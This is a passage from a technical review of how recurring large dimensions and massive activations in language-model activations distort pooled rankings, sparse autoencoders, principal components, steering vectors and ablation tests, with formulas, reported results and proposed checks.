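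In models that average over tokens, some of the concentrated variance may reflect sentence length, because a longer sentence dilutes a large first-token value more.

Some researchers now routinely remove large dimensions. For example, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) drops the five highest-variance dimensions before comparing clean and altered inputs. But Parupudi's results suggest that dropping a fixed number of dimensions will remove useful information from some models.

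Standardization also makes cosine similarities harder to interpret. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds that it removes the shared bias but leaves cosine values crowded near zero. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.016 in magnitude, so even a small cosine may be well above chance.

### Counting, signs, layers and labels

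Ranking dimensions by how often they appear among each prompt's largest values can put the least informative ones first. Knowing whether a dimension is on a prompt's list of largest values gives at most one bit of information about the prompt, and it gives a full bit only if the dimension appears for half of the prompts. If it appears for 90 per cent of them, the maximum is 0.47 bits. If it appears for all of them, its presence gives no information about the prompt, though its exact value might.

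The same constants make the lists for different subjects look alike. *Embracing Anisotropy* examines the ten highest-ranked dimensions for high school biology and for high school mathematics, and eight are the same. The other two are 682 and 2106 for biology, and 987 and 1046 for mathematics. Comparing the lists is more useful than reading either one alone because it leaves out the shared dimensions and keeps those most likely to be related to the subject.

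Longer lists reduce this problem. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) measures the overlap between the 1,024 largest of 5,376 dimensions, so a few dimensions that are always large have little effect on it. The overlap is above 0.99 where the model's state is stable and falls as low as 0.30 where the state shifts.

Taking absolute values discards the sign. A dimension that is 5 in one group and −5 in the other has the same average magnitude in both, although it separates them perfectly. Absolute values also keep noise from cancelling. Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has an average magnitude of 0.8, however many prompts are averaged.

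*Embracing Anisotropy* ranks dimensions by absolute size but lists their top tokens by signed value. This works badly for dimension 1393, which ranks second in both subjects. For the question about respiration, its tenth-highest value is −30.4, so its value is −30.4 or lower at every token outside the top ten. The listed tokens, such as a question mark and the word "alphabet", are therefore mostly the ones where this dimension is least extreme.

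Pooling over layers adds a different error. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations that one block writes persist from layer 2 to layer 30, so counting over layers counts this one event 29 times. An average over layers can also fail to describe any single layer. In XLNet, the top dimension's share of expected similarity is 4 per cent in layer 2, 70 per cent in layer 5 and over 99 per cent in layer 11.

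The last error is to assume that a dimension represents a concept. *Embracing Anisotropy* interprets dimension 334 as a marker of the text's subject, but its value barely differs between "biology" (147.3) and "mathematics" (146.6). The interpretation rests on where the dimension's highest values fall after the first two tokens, which is on words such as "biology", "Krebs" and "cellular" in biology prompts and "mathematics" and "probability" in mathematics prompts. These word lists differ mainly because the prompts contain different words. The dimension may still respond to content words in general, since its value is higher at "biology" than at "questions" (118.0).

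Dimension 2106 is a better candidate for a link to biology. Its highest values fall on "ATP", "phosphorylation" and "fatty", and its variance is 80 in biology prompts versus 34 in mathematics prompts. But a dimension's value is a sum over many features, each multiplied by its weight in that dimension. Several unrelated features could raise the value of dimension 2106, and a feature for biology could have most of its weight in other dimensions.

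### When pooling is the right method

Pooling is the right choice for finding what stays constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged LLaMA2-7B's massive activations over 100 sequences and then fixed them at those averages while the model ran. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47, so for that text the averages were the useful result and the deviations from them were noise.

A pooled ranking can also predict which dimensions a model's accuracy depends on most. *Embracing Anisotropy* set each of the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b-it to zero and measured how much accuracy fell. On average, the 100 dimensions with the largest pooled values included 89 per cent of the ten whose removal reduced accuracy most on a subject, while a random 100 would include about 4 per cent. We would expect this if many of the largest dimensions are constants that later blocks rely on.

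However, some of the ranking seems specific to the subject. Zeroing a subject's fifth-ranked dimension lowered accuracy on that subject by 3.4 percentage points, while zeroing the fifth-ranked dimension from a randomly chosen other subject lowered it by 1.9 points. For the tenth-ranked dimensions, the losses were 3.4 and 1.8 points.

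## How do recurring dimensions distort standard interpretability tools?

Sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis and steering vectors all start from recorded activations, so large constant values can distort them as they distort a pooled ranking. A dimension that is large on most tokens moves the average activation far from zero. A massive activation gives one token much more weight than all the others. Subtracting the average corrects the shift but not the uneven weighting, and it can add distortion if tokens with massive activations have inflated the average.

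### Dead latents in sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers hope that each direction will match one feature of the language model. For an activation vector x, the SAE computes

z = f(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

where x̂ is the reconstruction, b and b_enc are learned bias vectors, and f sets negative entries to zero. In a TopK SAE, f also sets everything except the k largest entries to zero. Each entry of z is a *latent*, with its own row w of encoder weights and its own direction in W_dec. A latent that is zero for every input is dead, and its direction goes unused. (Most papers call these "dead features".)

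Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on different models and found almost no dead latents for GPT-2 but 72 per cent for AlphaFold3. They explain the gap with an example. Suppose one dimension is about 1,000 for every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The biases start at zero. A latent with a weight of 0.01 for the large dimension receives +10 from it on every input, and a latent with a weight of −0.01 receives −10. Each latent's weight vector has length one, so the other dimensions typically change the sum by only about 1. As a result, the first latent fires on every input, while the second is dead because it never fires.

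The general case follows from splitting the sum into a constant and a varying part:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. If w is a random direction in d dimensions, the constant part has a standard deviation across latents of ‖μ‖/√d. The varying part has a standard deviation across inputs of about ‖σ‖/√d, where σ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. Among N inputs, the varying part reaches a maximum of about C standard deviations, with C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. For 100,000 inputs, C is about 4.26. A latent is dead if its constant part is too negative for even this maximum to bring the sum above zero, which gives

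share of dead latents = Φ(−C/γ), with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ as before

In a TopK SAE, a latent must also be among the k largest at least once. The predicted share of latents that never rank in the top k is Φ(t − C/γ), where t is 2.42 for 64 active latents out of 8,192. This approximation works well only for γ above about 3.

| γ | Never above zero | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | about 3% |
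| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

With 4,096 dimensions, the example above has ‖μ‖ = 1,000 and ‖σ‖ ≈ 64, so γ is about 15.6, close to the value for AlphaFold3. About 39 per cent of latents can never fire, another 39 per cent are positive on every input, and only the remaining fifth or so respond to the input's content.

γ does not depend on the number of dimensions or on how the mean is spread across them. Ten dimensions with means of 316 do as much damage as one with a mean of 1,000. Rotating the activations so that the mean is no longer concentrated in single coordinates would therefore not help an SAE.

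Across 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes, Simon and colleagues compared γ with the share of latents that were dead at the start of training. The rank correlation was 0.82 for latents that are never positive and 0.89 for those that never reach the top k. The formula predicts too many dead latents in layers with heavy-tailed activations, where a rare extreme input can still activate a latent.

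Training can in principle repair the damage, because the bias b can learn the average activation and subtract it, but this is very slow when γ is high: on artificial data with γ of 30 or more, b had reached only 50 to 70 per cent of the average after 2 million steps. Setting b to the centre of the activations before training avoids this delay. This *mean-centring* lowered the initial share of dead latents from 83 per cent to almost zero for ESM3, a protein model, and from 98 to under 5 per cent for AlphaFold3. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred SAE four times as large.

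### How far this applies to language models

The severe cases of dead latents were all in protein, genomic and vision models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents for every language model they tried. Some language-model layers began with many dead latents, such as 33 per cent in layer 11 of GPT-2, but centring reduced the initial share to zero in all of them.

These language models were GPT-2, two Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters and two versions of ModernBERT, an encoder model. The study included no Llama, Qwen or Gemma model. Cao and colleagues found that the average accounts for most extreme values in the deeper layers of Qwen3-0.6B late in training. Models of that kind could therefore have a higher γ, but this has not been measured.

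Centring on the mean can increase the share of dead latents, as it did in one layer of ModernBERT. Without centring, 55 per cent of latents were dead at the start. Subtracting the mean raised this to 89 per cent, because a few tokens with extremely long vectors had pulled the mean away from most tokens. Subtracting the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, reduced it to zero. The mean and the geometric median were nearly the same for 15 of the 19 models.

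The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B could cause the same problem. If one token in 128 has the value 2,557 in a dimension where the others have 0.2, the average is about 20. Centring subtracts this average, which gives every ordinary token an offset of about −20 where it had almost none.

### How SAE builders treat the first token

A long first-token vector also distorts what an SAE learns to reconstruct. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, a spike token's vector has a length of about 2,968, while an ordinary token with 0.5 in every dimension has a length of 32. If one token in 1,000 is a spike token, it accounts for about 90 per cent of the total squared length. An SAE that reconstructed this token perfectly and returned zero for the other 999 would appear to explain about 90 per cent of the activations.

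SAE builders usually avoid this by leaving the token out. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, excludes beginning-of-sequence, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. It then multiplies all activations by one fixed number so that their mean squared length is 1. Scaling the 1,000 tokens above this way, with the spike token included, would give an ordinary token a squared length of only 0.10.

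*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope exclude the same special tokens, while Qwen Scope removes activations with large norms (lengths) but doesn't specify the threshold. The paper therefore tries cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. Filtering by norm makes sense for Qwen models because at least some of them have no beginning-of-sequence token to exclude.

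*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) drops the first position of every training sequence, whatever token is there, because that position can attend only to itself. This leaves 2,047 activations from each 2,048-token sequence. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) excludes beginning-of-sequence and padding tokens in its experiments on Gemma 2 2B.

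Filtering rules based on special tokens or position would miss the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B. Magnitudes of 802 and 477 give that token's vector a length of about 934. In the 1,000-token example, it would account for 46 per cent of the squared length left after the first token is removed. All three norm thresholds would catch it, since 934 is 29 times the length of an ordinary vector. However, an SAE trained on filtered activations is not trained to represent the tokens its builders removed, so its latents are poor evidence about what happens at those tokens.

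### Latents that fire on many tokens

SAEs for language models also have *dense* latents, which fire far more often than sparse features should. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examines those that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mostly in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The training data for these SAEs left out the beginning-of-sequence token, so the dense latents can't have learned to reconstruct a massive activation at that token.

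In one experiment, researchers zeroed layer 25 activations along the directions of the dense latents and trained a new SAE on the result. It had far fewer dense latents than an SAE trained after zeroing an equal number of non-dense directions. The density therefore comes from the model's activations, not from a fault in SAE training. But zeroing a direction removes both its average value and its variation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the dense latents represent constants.

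Better evidence on that point is that many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies both above and below the level set by the bias. A constant would need only one latent, or none if the bias absorbed it.

Some of these quantities are useful to the model. Some latents track a token's distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. One pair in layer 25 correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token. Removing the activity along this pair's direction lowered the entropy, but much less when the normalization factor was held fixed. The direction seems to work largely by rescaling the other directions, much as Qiu and colleagues propose for residual sinks. Other dense latents lie almost entirely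 within the first principal components of the activations and may do little more than reconstruct them.

Discarding every latent above some firing rate would remove information about position and uncertainty along with any constant latents. Comparing a latent's strength across prompts at matching positions would distinguish position from uncertainty better than its firing rate can.

### Principal components and compression valleys

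Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. In the 1,000-token example, the first direction almost exactly matches the spike token's vector, so nearly all its weight is in dimensions 1415 and 2533. A plot of the first component would separate the spike token from the other 999. Subtracting the average first, as is standard, does not prevent this, because it changes the spike token's vector by only about 0.1 per cent.

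The same effect has influenced theories of how models process text. Researchers often describe the spread of activations with *matrix entropy*. For a matrix X with one row per token and singular values sⱼ, it is

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ = sⱼ² / ‖X‖²

and ‖X‖² is the total squared length of the rows. H is zero if all rows lie along one direction and high if they spread evenly over many. In many models, it drops sharply in the middle layers, a pattern known as a *compression valley*. One explanation was that these layers discard details the model doesn't need.

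Queipo-de-Llano et al. prove that a massive activation is enough to produce the drop. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value equals the most squared length that any single direction can capture. The first token's own direction captures all of M, plus a share a of R that depends on how well the other vectors line up with it. Dividing by the total gives

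p₁ ≥ (c + a)/(c + 1), where c = M/R

so a large enough c forces p₁ towards 1 and the entropy towards zero, even if the other tokens point in completely different directions. The table applies the paper's bounds to the LLaMA2-7B example, with one spike token and a = 0.

| Tokens in the text | Share of the strongest direction, at least | Entropy, at most | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
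| 100 | 98.9% | 0.17 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1.5 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 4,096 | 68% | 4.8 bits | 12.0 bits |

Matrix entropy makes the same activations look almost completely compressed in a short text and much less so in a long one. Comparing it between datasets therefore requires texts of equal length.

In six models tested on 7,500 school mathematics problems, the norm of the first token's vector rose at the same layers where the entropy fell, and the layer-to-layer changes in the two had an average correlation of −0.9. Queipo-de-Llano et al. also prevented the massive activation in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first feed-forward block adds to the first token. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Pythia-410M, a similar intervention removed the compression but not the sinks.

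They report the same combination of long first-token vectors, low entropy and attention sinks in GPT-OSS 120B, although Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations at real tokens in GPT-OSS. The two teams may be using different criteria, since a vector can be much longer than the others without containing any value in the thousands.

These results undermine the use of low matrix entropy as evidence that middle layers compress information about the text. Lengthening the first token's vector doesn't change the information in the other vectors, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that normalization removes the extra length before the next block processes the vector.

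Queipo-de-Llano et al. instead regard the compression as real and propose that it helps with tasks that need only a summary of the text. As evidence, they show that linear classifiers trained on hidden states perform best at 25 to 75 per cent of a model's depth, while next-token prediction keeps improving up to the last layer. But middle layers could be good for classification simply because they contain rich information about the text. The ablations measured only entropy, sinks and vector length, so they don't show whether classification gets worse without the massive activation.

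Recomputing the entropy without the spike tokens' rows would be a more direct check, and it wouldn't alter the model. If the valley remained, we could conclude that the other tokens' vectors had become more alike.

### Steering vectors

A *steering vector* is a vector that researchers add to the residual stream while a model runs, to push its output towards some property such as a friendly tone. A simple way to get one is to average the activations for texts that have the property. The trouble is that each activation also contains an offset common to all texts. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write an activation as

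xᵢ = αᵢ f + b + vᵢ

where f is the direction of the property, b the common offset and vᵢ whatever is specific to that text. As in a pooled ranking, averaging cancels the vᵢ but leaves b at full strength.

In GPT-2 XL, the average activations for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories each favor the same top five tokens: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". When the average over general training text is subtracted, the fantasy vector favors words such as "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports vector favors words such as "victorious" and "triumph".

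Centring also improved steering with vectors meant to make GPT-J-6B carry out tasks such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, accuracy over six tasks rose from 29.2 to 45.7 per cent, mostly because of large gains on naming capitals and translating into French. Some other layers showed no improvement, and the size of the common offset didn't predict which layers would benefit.

Subtracting the activations for a contrasting text has a similar effect. In *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) points out that the offset cancels when one subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". The choice of contrast determines what else cancels. Subtracting the average activations over all kinds of stories from the average over sports stories removes what stories have in common, and the remaining vector favored "scoreboard" and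 "Wembley".

Spike tokens can still distort the result if the two averages include every position, as in the method of Jorgensen and colleagues. Leaving out spike tokens prevents this. Suppose the target texts have 100 tokens, the general texts have 1,000, and the first token's vector has a length of about 2,970, as in LLaMA2-7B. That token contributes a vector of length 29.7 to the target average and 3.0 to the general average. Subtraction leaves a vector of length 26.7 that has nothing to do with the property, compared with a length of 32 for an ordinary token's whole vector.

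Later work shows that steering can fail even when the common offset cancels. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested the chat version of LLaMA2-7B on 36 datasets of questions about its behavior. They recorded activations at the answer token, once with an answer that shows the behavior and once with one that doesn't, and averaged the differences to get a steering vector. Subtracting the activations removes any constant offset at that token. Steering still made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

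Steering worked better where the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Where they were scattered, their average described few of the examples well. Centring also doesn't stop a few unusually large differences, like those *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* found in Gemma 3 27B, from setting the direction of the whole vector.

### Choosing a repair

Dropping spike tokens and centring the activations help little when a few directions hold nearly all the remaining variance. Simon and colleagues found that 4 of 4,096 principal components contain 99 per cent of the variance in the genomic model Evo1. Latents aligned with those components almost always take the top k places. Centring lowered the initial share of dead latents only from 96 to 73 per cent.

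Standardizing each dimension lowered the share of dead latents further, to 49 per cent, but left the correlations between dimensions in place. *Whitening* removes these too, by rotating the activations onto their principal components and rescaling each component to a variance of 1. It eliminated dead latents, but the SAE must then reconstruct very weak directions as accurately as those that originally had 1,000 times the variance. Partial whitening, which raised each component's variance to the power 0.4, was enough to eliminate dead latents in Evo1. Centring was enough for all the language models in the study.

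| Repair | What it fixes | What it leaves | What it may throw away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping spike tokens | One token dominating an SAE's loss, a spectrum or an average | The offset shared by ordinary tokens | Everything about those tokens, including how they act as sinks |
| Subtracting the mean | The shared offset in SAEs and steering vectors | Spike tokens, which can also corrupt the mean | Constants the model relies on, and anything the averaged texts have in common |
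| Subtracting the geometric median | The shared offset, even with some spike tokens in the data | Spike tokens themselves | The same constants |
| Standardizing each dimension | Single dimensions with very high variance | Correlations between dimensions | Differences in scale that the model may use |
| Whitening | Variance concentrated in a few directions | Features that don't lie along a consistent direction | The relative strength of directions; it can also amplify noise |

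An SAE loses less from centring than the table may suggest. Its latents no longer represent the constant, but the SAE adds b back after decoding, so the reconstruction still includes it.

It is also safer to drop spike tokens first, then centre, then rescale. If one token in 1,000 has the value 2,557 in a dimension, that dimension's standard deviation is about 81. Standardizing before dropping the spike token would shrink a difference of 0.5 between two ordinary tokens to 0.006, and any information in that dimension would almost disappear.

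## How can one test what a recurring dimension does?

Researchers test what a dimension does by replacing its value while the model runs and measuring how the predictions change. The most useful comparison is between *zero ablation*, which sets the value to zero, and *mean ablation*, which sets it to its average over many inputs. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing the massive activations ruins the model's performance, while fixing them at their averages has no measurable effect. The model's performance therefore depends on these values, even though they carry almost no information about the prompt. Massive activations in other models are also mostly close to constant, but zeroing them does little harm in nearly half of the models tested.

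### Zero against the mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations of two LLaMA2 models in the layer where these activations first appear, then ran the remaining layers as usual.

| Model | Massive activations | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |
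| LLaMA2-13B | Intact | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their means | 4.88 | 71.92% |

In the 7B model, the change zeroes only four values. Random guessing would score roughly 40 per cent on average, since three of the tasks offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. The models with zeroed values therefore did no better than guessing. Zeroing the same number of activations of about median size had no effect.

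*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, points out that zero ablation removes both a value's mean μ and its deviation δ, while mean ablation removes only δ. In LLaMA2-7B, removing δ has no measurable effect, so the damage from zero ablation must come from losing μ, which is the same for every prompt.

Normalization explains why μ matters so much. Without the two large values, normalization no longer shrinks the first token's other entries, so the token has ordinary key and value vectors and many heads lose their attention sink. Fixing the two values at their means leaves the normalized vector practically unchanged.

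Some of the damage may come from the size of the change. Zero is 18 standard deviations from the first value's usual level (2,557/141). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that zero is an arbitrary value, because it isn't inherently a neutral state for a model's components. The control with median-sized activations doesn't account for the size of the change, since it moves each value by only about 0.2.

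A better control would move the value 2,557 to a different dimension of the same token. The vector would keep its length, so normalization would still shrink the other entries, but the key would point in a new direction. If the model still collapsed, we could conclude that it depends on this particular dimension and not just on the vector's length. Apparently nobody has published this test for massive activations.

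### The same test on more models

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a much wider range of models. Seventeen of their 18 models had massive activations when each text was preceded by a beginning-of-sequence token. The arrows show WikiText perplexity before and after zeroing these activations.

| Effect of zeroing | Models |
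|---|---|
| Collapse | LLaMA2-7B (5.13 → 8,977), LLaMA-3.2-1B (9.07 → 6,249), LLaMA-3.2-3B (7.26 → 18,441), OLMo-7B (7.14 → 15,550), Mistral-7B (4.99 → 26 million), Gemma-7B (6.40 → about 3 × 10²⁴) |
| 10 to 25 times higher | Falcon-7B (10.9 → 110), Gemma-2-2B (8.05 → 102), Gemma-3-4B (6.88 → 172) |
| 2 to 11 per cent higher | Falcon-2-11B (4.91 → 5.28), Gemma-2-9B (6.38 → 7.09), Gemma-3-1B (9.79 → 10.21), Phi-4 (6.08 → 6.23) |
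| Under 1 per cent change | GPT-2 (30.42 → 30.57), Phi-2 (64.40 → 64.30), OPT-6.7B (10.99 → 10.99), Gemma-3-12B (5.49 → 5.52) |

The 2024 paper concluded that massive activations act as "fixed but important biases" in language models. In these results, they are important in only about half of the models. Size doesn't predict which ones, since Gemma-3-4B degrades badly while the 1B and 12B versions hardly degrade. All six models that collapse have gated feed-forward blocks, such as SwiGLU, but so do Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B, which don't collapse.

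Owen and colleagues also found no clear indicator of how much harm zeroing does. They describe a weak pattern in which zeroing does more harm if the activations rise abruptly in the first layers, stay constant, and fall abruptly at the end. Gemma-7B is an exception because its largest value spikes in the last layer.

In the same runs, mean ablation left perplexity almost unchanged. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if every text starts with the same token, that token's activations are identical in every text, and replacing them with their mean changes nothing. Only replacing massive activations at later tokens tests the claim.

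The runs without a beginning-of-sequence token are more informative, because the first token then differs between texts. The 2024 experiments also left out this token. Fourteen models still had massive activations without it. In 12 of them, mean ablation changed perplexity by less than 2 per cent on all three collections of text. In the other two, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, perplexity rose by 2.5 to 7.4 per cent.

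That exception may come from using the same mean for different words. In these two models, Owen and colleagues also found massive activations at content words such as "polished" and "cold". They used one mean for the first token and another for all later tokens, which would remove any differences in value between these words. Either the model uses those differences or the shared mean fits some of the words poorly. Using a separate mean for each kind of token could show which explanation is right.

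### Why the results differ

The reported damage varies even for the same model. Zeroing raised LLaMA2-7B's perplexity to infinity in the 2024 experiment and to 8,977 in the 2025 one. The setups differed, since the intact model's perplexity also differs between the two, and the infinity could be a numerical overflow. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because the model could no longer predict text usefully in either experiment.

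The layer at which the values are zeroed probably matters more. Both teams zeroed them once, where they first appear. This removes a massive activation that a single block writes, as in LLaMA2-7B. But in Phi-2 and OPT the values accumulate gradually over many layers, and in Falcon-2-11B they rise in several steps, so later blocks could restore much of what the ablation removed. All three models still work after the ablation. This doesn't explain Gemma-2-2B, whose values also grow with depth but whose perplexity rose more than tenfold. Recording the dimension after the ablation would show whether its value returns, and zeroing it after every block would keep it from returning. Neither result seems to be available for these models.

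Results from Gemma-2-9B are another reason to distrust a small effect. Zeroing the model's massive activations raised perplexity only from 6.38 to 7.09, but leaving out the beginning-of-sequence token, which also left the model without massive activations, raised it to 122.6. The model must therefore either rely on something else about the token or rebuild the activations after a single ablation.

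The negligible effect in GPT-2 seems to contradict Conjecture's article, which says that zeroing the outlier dimensions has a large effect on the loss. The interventions probably differ. Conjecture describes dimensions that stand out across the tokens of a sequence, and zeroing such a dimension everywhere removes far more than zeroing one or two massive values at one layer. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Conjecture gives no figures or procedure in that passage.

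*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* reports that zeroing the six largest activations in Pythia 160M cut its accuracy from 41.2 to 21.1 per cent, and that zeroing the four largest in a small GPT trained on Shakespeare cut its accuracy from 63.5 to 26.0 per cent. Zeroing random activations changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

These losses aren't comparable with a perplexity in the thousands. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a few confident mistakes can raise it sharply. If a model gave the correct token a probability of 10⁻³⁰ at a tenth of positions, that alone would multiply perplexity by about 1,000, while accuracy could fall by at most ten points.

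The same paper measured the share of predictions that stay the same when an attacker slightly perturbs the input. In the small GPT, zeroing reduced this share from 59.4 to 2.0 per cent. The paper's explanation is that massive activations keep a token's vector away from the points where the network's non-linear functions switch, so small perturbations have little effect. But the ablated model had already lost more than half of its accuracy, and a badly damaged model might be unstable for other reasons. Mean ablation would be a good check, because if a constant activation provides stability, it should still do so when set to its average value.

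Other published ablations target different dimensions. Zeroing last-layer outliers lowers accuracy by many points in some models and hardly at all in others. Zeroing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity often has less effect than one would expect from their size.

### A sequence of tests

It makes sense to begin with tests that need only recordings, since they often decide which intervention is worth running.

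Plotting the dimension's value at each token position, with one plot per layer and several prompts overlaid, shows whether it is large at one token or at most of them. A spike at the first token or first full stop suggests a massive activation, while high values across the whole text suggest an outlier dimension, which may play a role in normalization or in the output.

One test is to rank the dimensions again after excluding the first token and any shared prefix from the analysis. If a dimension drops off the list, it ranked high because of those tokens. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) leaves the first token out of its averaged plots for GPT-2 because that token behaves differently. The first token should still be in the model's input. Gemma-2-2B's perplexity rises from 8 to 57 when its beginning-of-sequence token is removed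 from the input, so activations recorded that way would come from a malfunctioning model.

One test is to compare an activation's mean (μ) with its standard deviation (σ) at matching positions. The ratio |μ|/σ is 18 for the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B and 87 for the largest in LLaMA2-13B, but about 0.2 for an activation at the top 1 per cent of magnitudes in the 7B model. A high ratio means that the dimension is nearly constant at those positions. The small remaining variation may still matter, which only an intervention can test.

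One test is to measure how much attention the token with the large value receives. If many heads attend to it, an attention sink is the first explanation to consider. Under the account by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the token's keys should also be nearly the same for every prompt. If the token gets little attention, the value may have another role or be left over from earlier layers. Finding high attention and a large value at the same token shows only a correlation, so testing whether the value causes the attention requires changing the value and checking whether the attention changes.

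**Replace the value with zero, with its mean and with values from other prompts.** The combination of results says more than any one of them:

| Zero | Mean | Value from another prompt | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect | None | None | The model needs a constant |
| Large effect | Large effect | Large effect | The model uses the variation |
| Little effect | Little effect | Large effect | The model uses the variation, and the average is a neutral value |
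| None | None | None | The model doesn't need the value here, or later blocks restore it |

**One test is to inspect the weights that multiply the dimension.** Large weights in the key matrices would be evidence that the dimension affects attention, while unembedding weights that correlate with word frequency would be evidence that it helps favor common words. The calculation should include the learned scale factors of normalization, because a small factor can offset a large weight.

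### Choosing the replacement value

A mean ablation can have the same effect as a zero ablation if the mean is taken over the wrong tokens. Over a text of 4,096 tokens, a value of 2,600 at the first token averages to less than 1. Replacing the first token's value with that average would do practically the same damage as replacing it with zero, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses the dimension's variation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) avoids this by computing a separate mean for each token position. The first full stop appears at different positions in different texts, so its mean should be taken over first full stops.

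Similar results from zero and mean ablation are evidence about a large dimension only if the mean is that dimension's own. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested grammar in several models after replacing their most relevant units with either zero or a single average over all units and layers. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, this average was almost zero, and the two ablations gave nearly identical results, with correlations of 0.988 or more. In GPT-2, where mean activations are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

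*Resample ablation* replaces a dimension's value with its value from another prompt, so the replacement is one the model really produces. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) considers this probably the most principled option, partly because it respects outliers. Mean ablation averages the activations before replacing them, while resampling averages the effects of many separate replacements. Suppose a dimension is 30 for questions and −30 for statements. Its mean is 0, a value it never has, and the model might treat 0 as a lack of information. Replacing a question's 30 with −30 would instead wrongly indicate that the question is a statement.

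A value swapped in from another text should come from the same position, just as a mean should be taken over matching positions. If the position were chosen at random from another 4,096-token text, the first token would almost always receive an ordinary value. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares several rules for drawing replacement values for SAE latents and groups positions as 0, 1, 2–3, 4–7 and so on, with 64 onwards as the last group. In GPT-2, the choice of rule greatly affected which latents ranked highest. The same position-matched procedure would work for raw dimensions, but no one seems to have published results for massive activations. Dimensions 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B rise and fall together, so a fair test would take the replacement values for both from the same prompt.

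A swap also disturbs the model more than mean ablation does. If the values have a standard deviation of σ, replacing one with the mean typically moves it by σ. The difference between two independent values has a variance of 2σ², so a swap typically moves it by √2 σ, or 41 per cent more. For LLaMA2-7B's largest activation, the typical change is 199 with a swap and 141 with the mean. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points this out for a vision model, in which swaps did somewhat more damage than mean ablation. A slightly larger effect from swapping is therefore not evidence that the dimension contains information.

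If mean ablation damages the model's predictions, *optimal ablation* can help explain why. It searches for the constant replacement value that harms them least. If that constant works well, the mean was just a bad choice. Otherwise, the model must be using the variation in the dimension's value.

Zeroing a dimension that is large at most tokens also makes all the others larger after normalization. For example, if one entry is 32 and the other 4,095 are 0.5, zeroing the large entry makes the others 41 per cent larger. This alone could make predictions worse, even if no block reads the dimension. To separate this rescaling from the effect of losing the dimension itself, one can repeat the ablation with the normalization factor held at its original value. Researchers have done this for a pair of dense SAE latents, and it would directly test the theory that residual sinks exist to rescale other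 dimensions.

### Dimension 447 in GPT-2 small

Dimension 447 of GPT-2 small reaches about 3,000 at the first token and is not massive at any other position. In an exploratory analysis, increasing its normalized value by 0.1 raised attention to the first token for 99.9 per cent of heads and positions in layers 4 to 11. The effect was this consistent because almost all queries have a positive dot product with the key weights for dimension 447. The test used one short prompt, and such a small change doesn't show how much attention to the first token would remain without the dimension.

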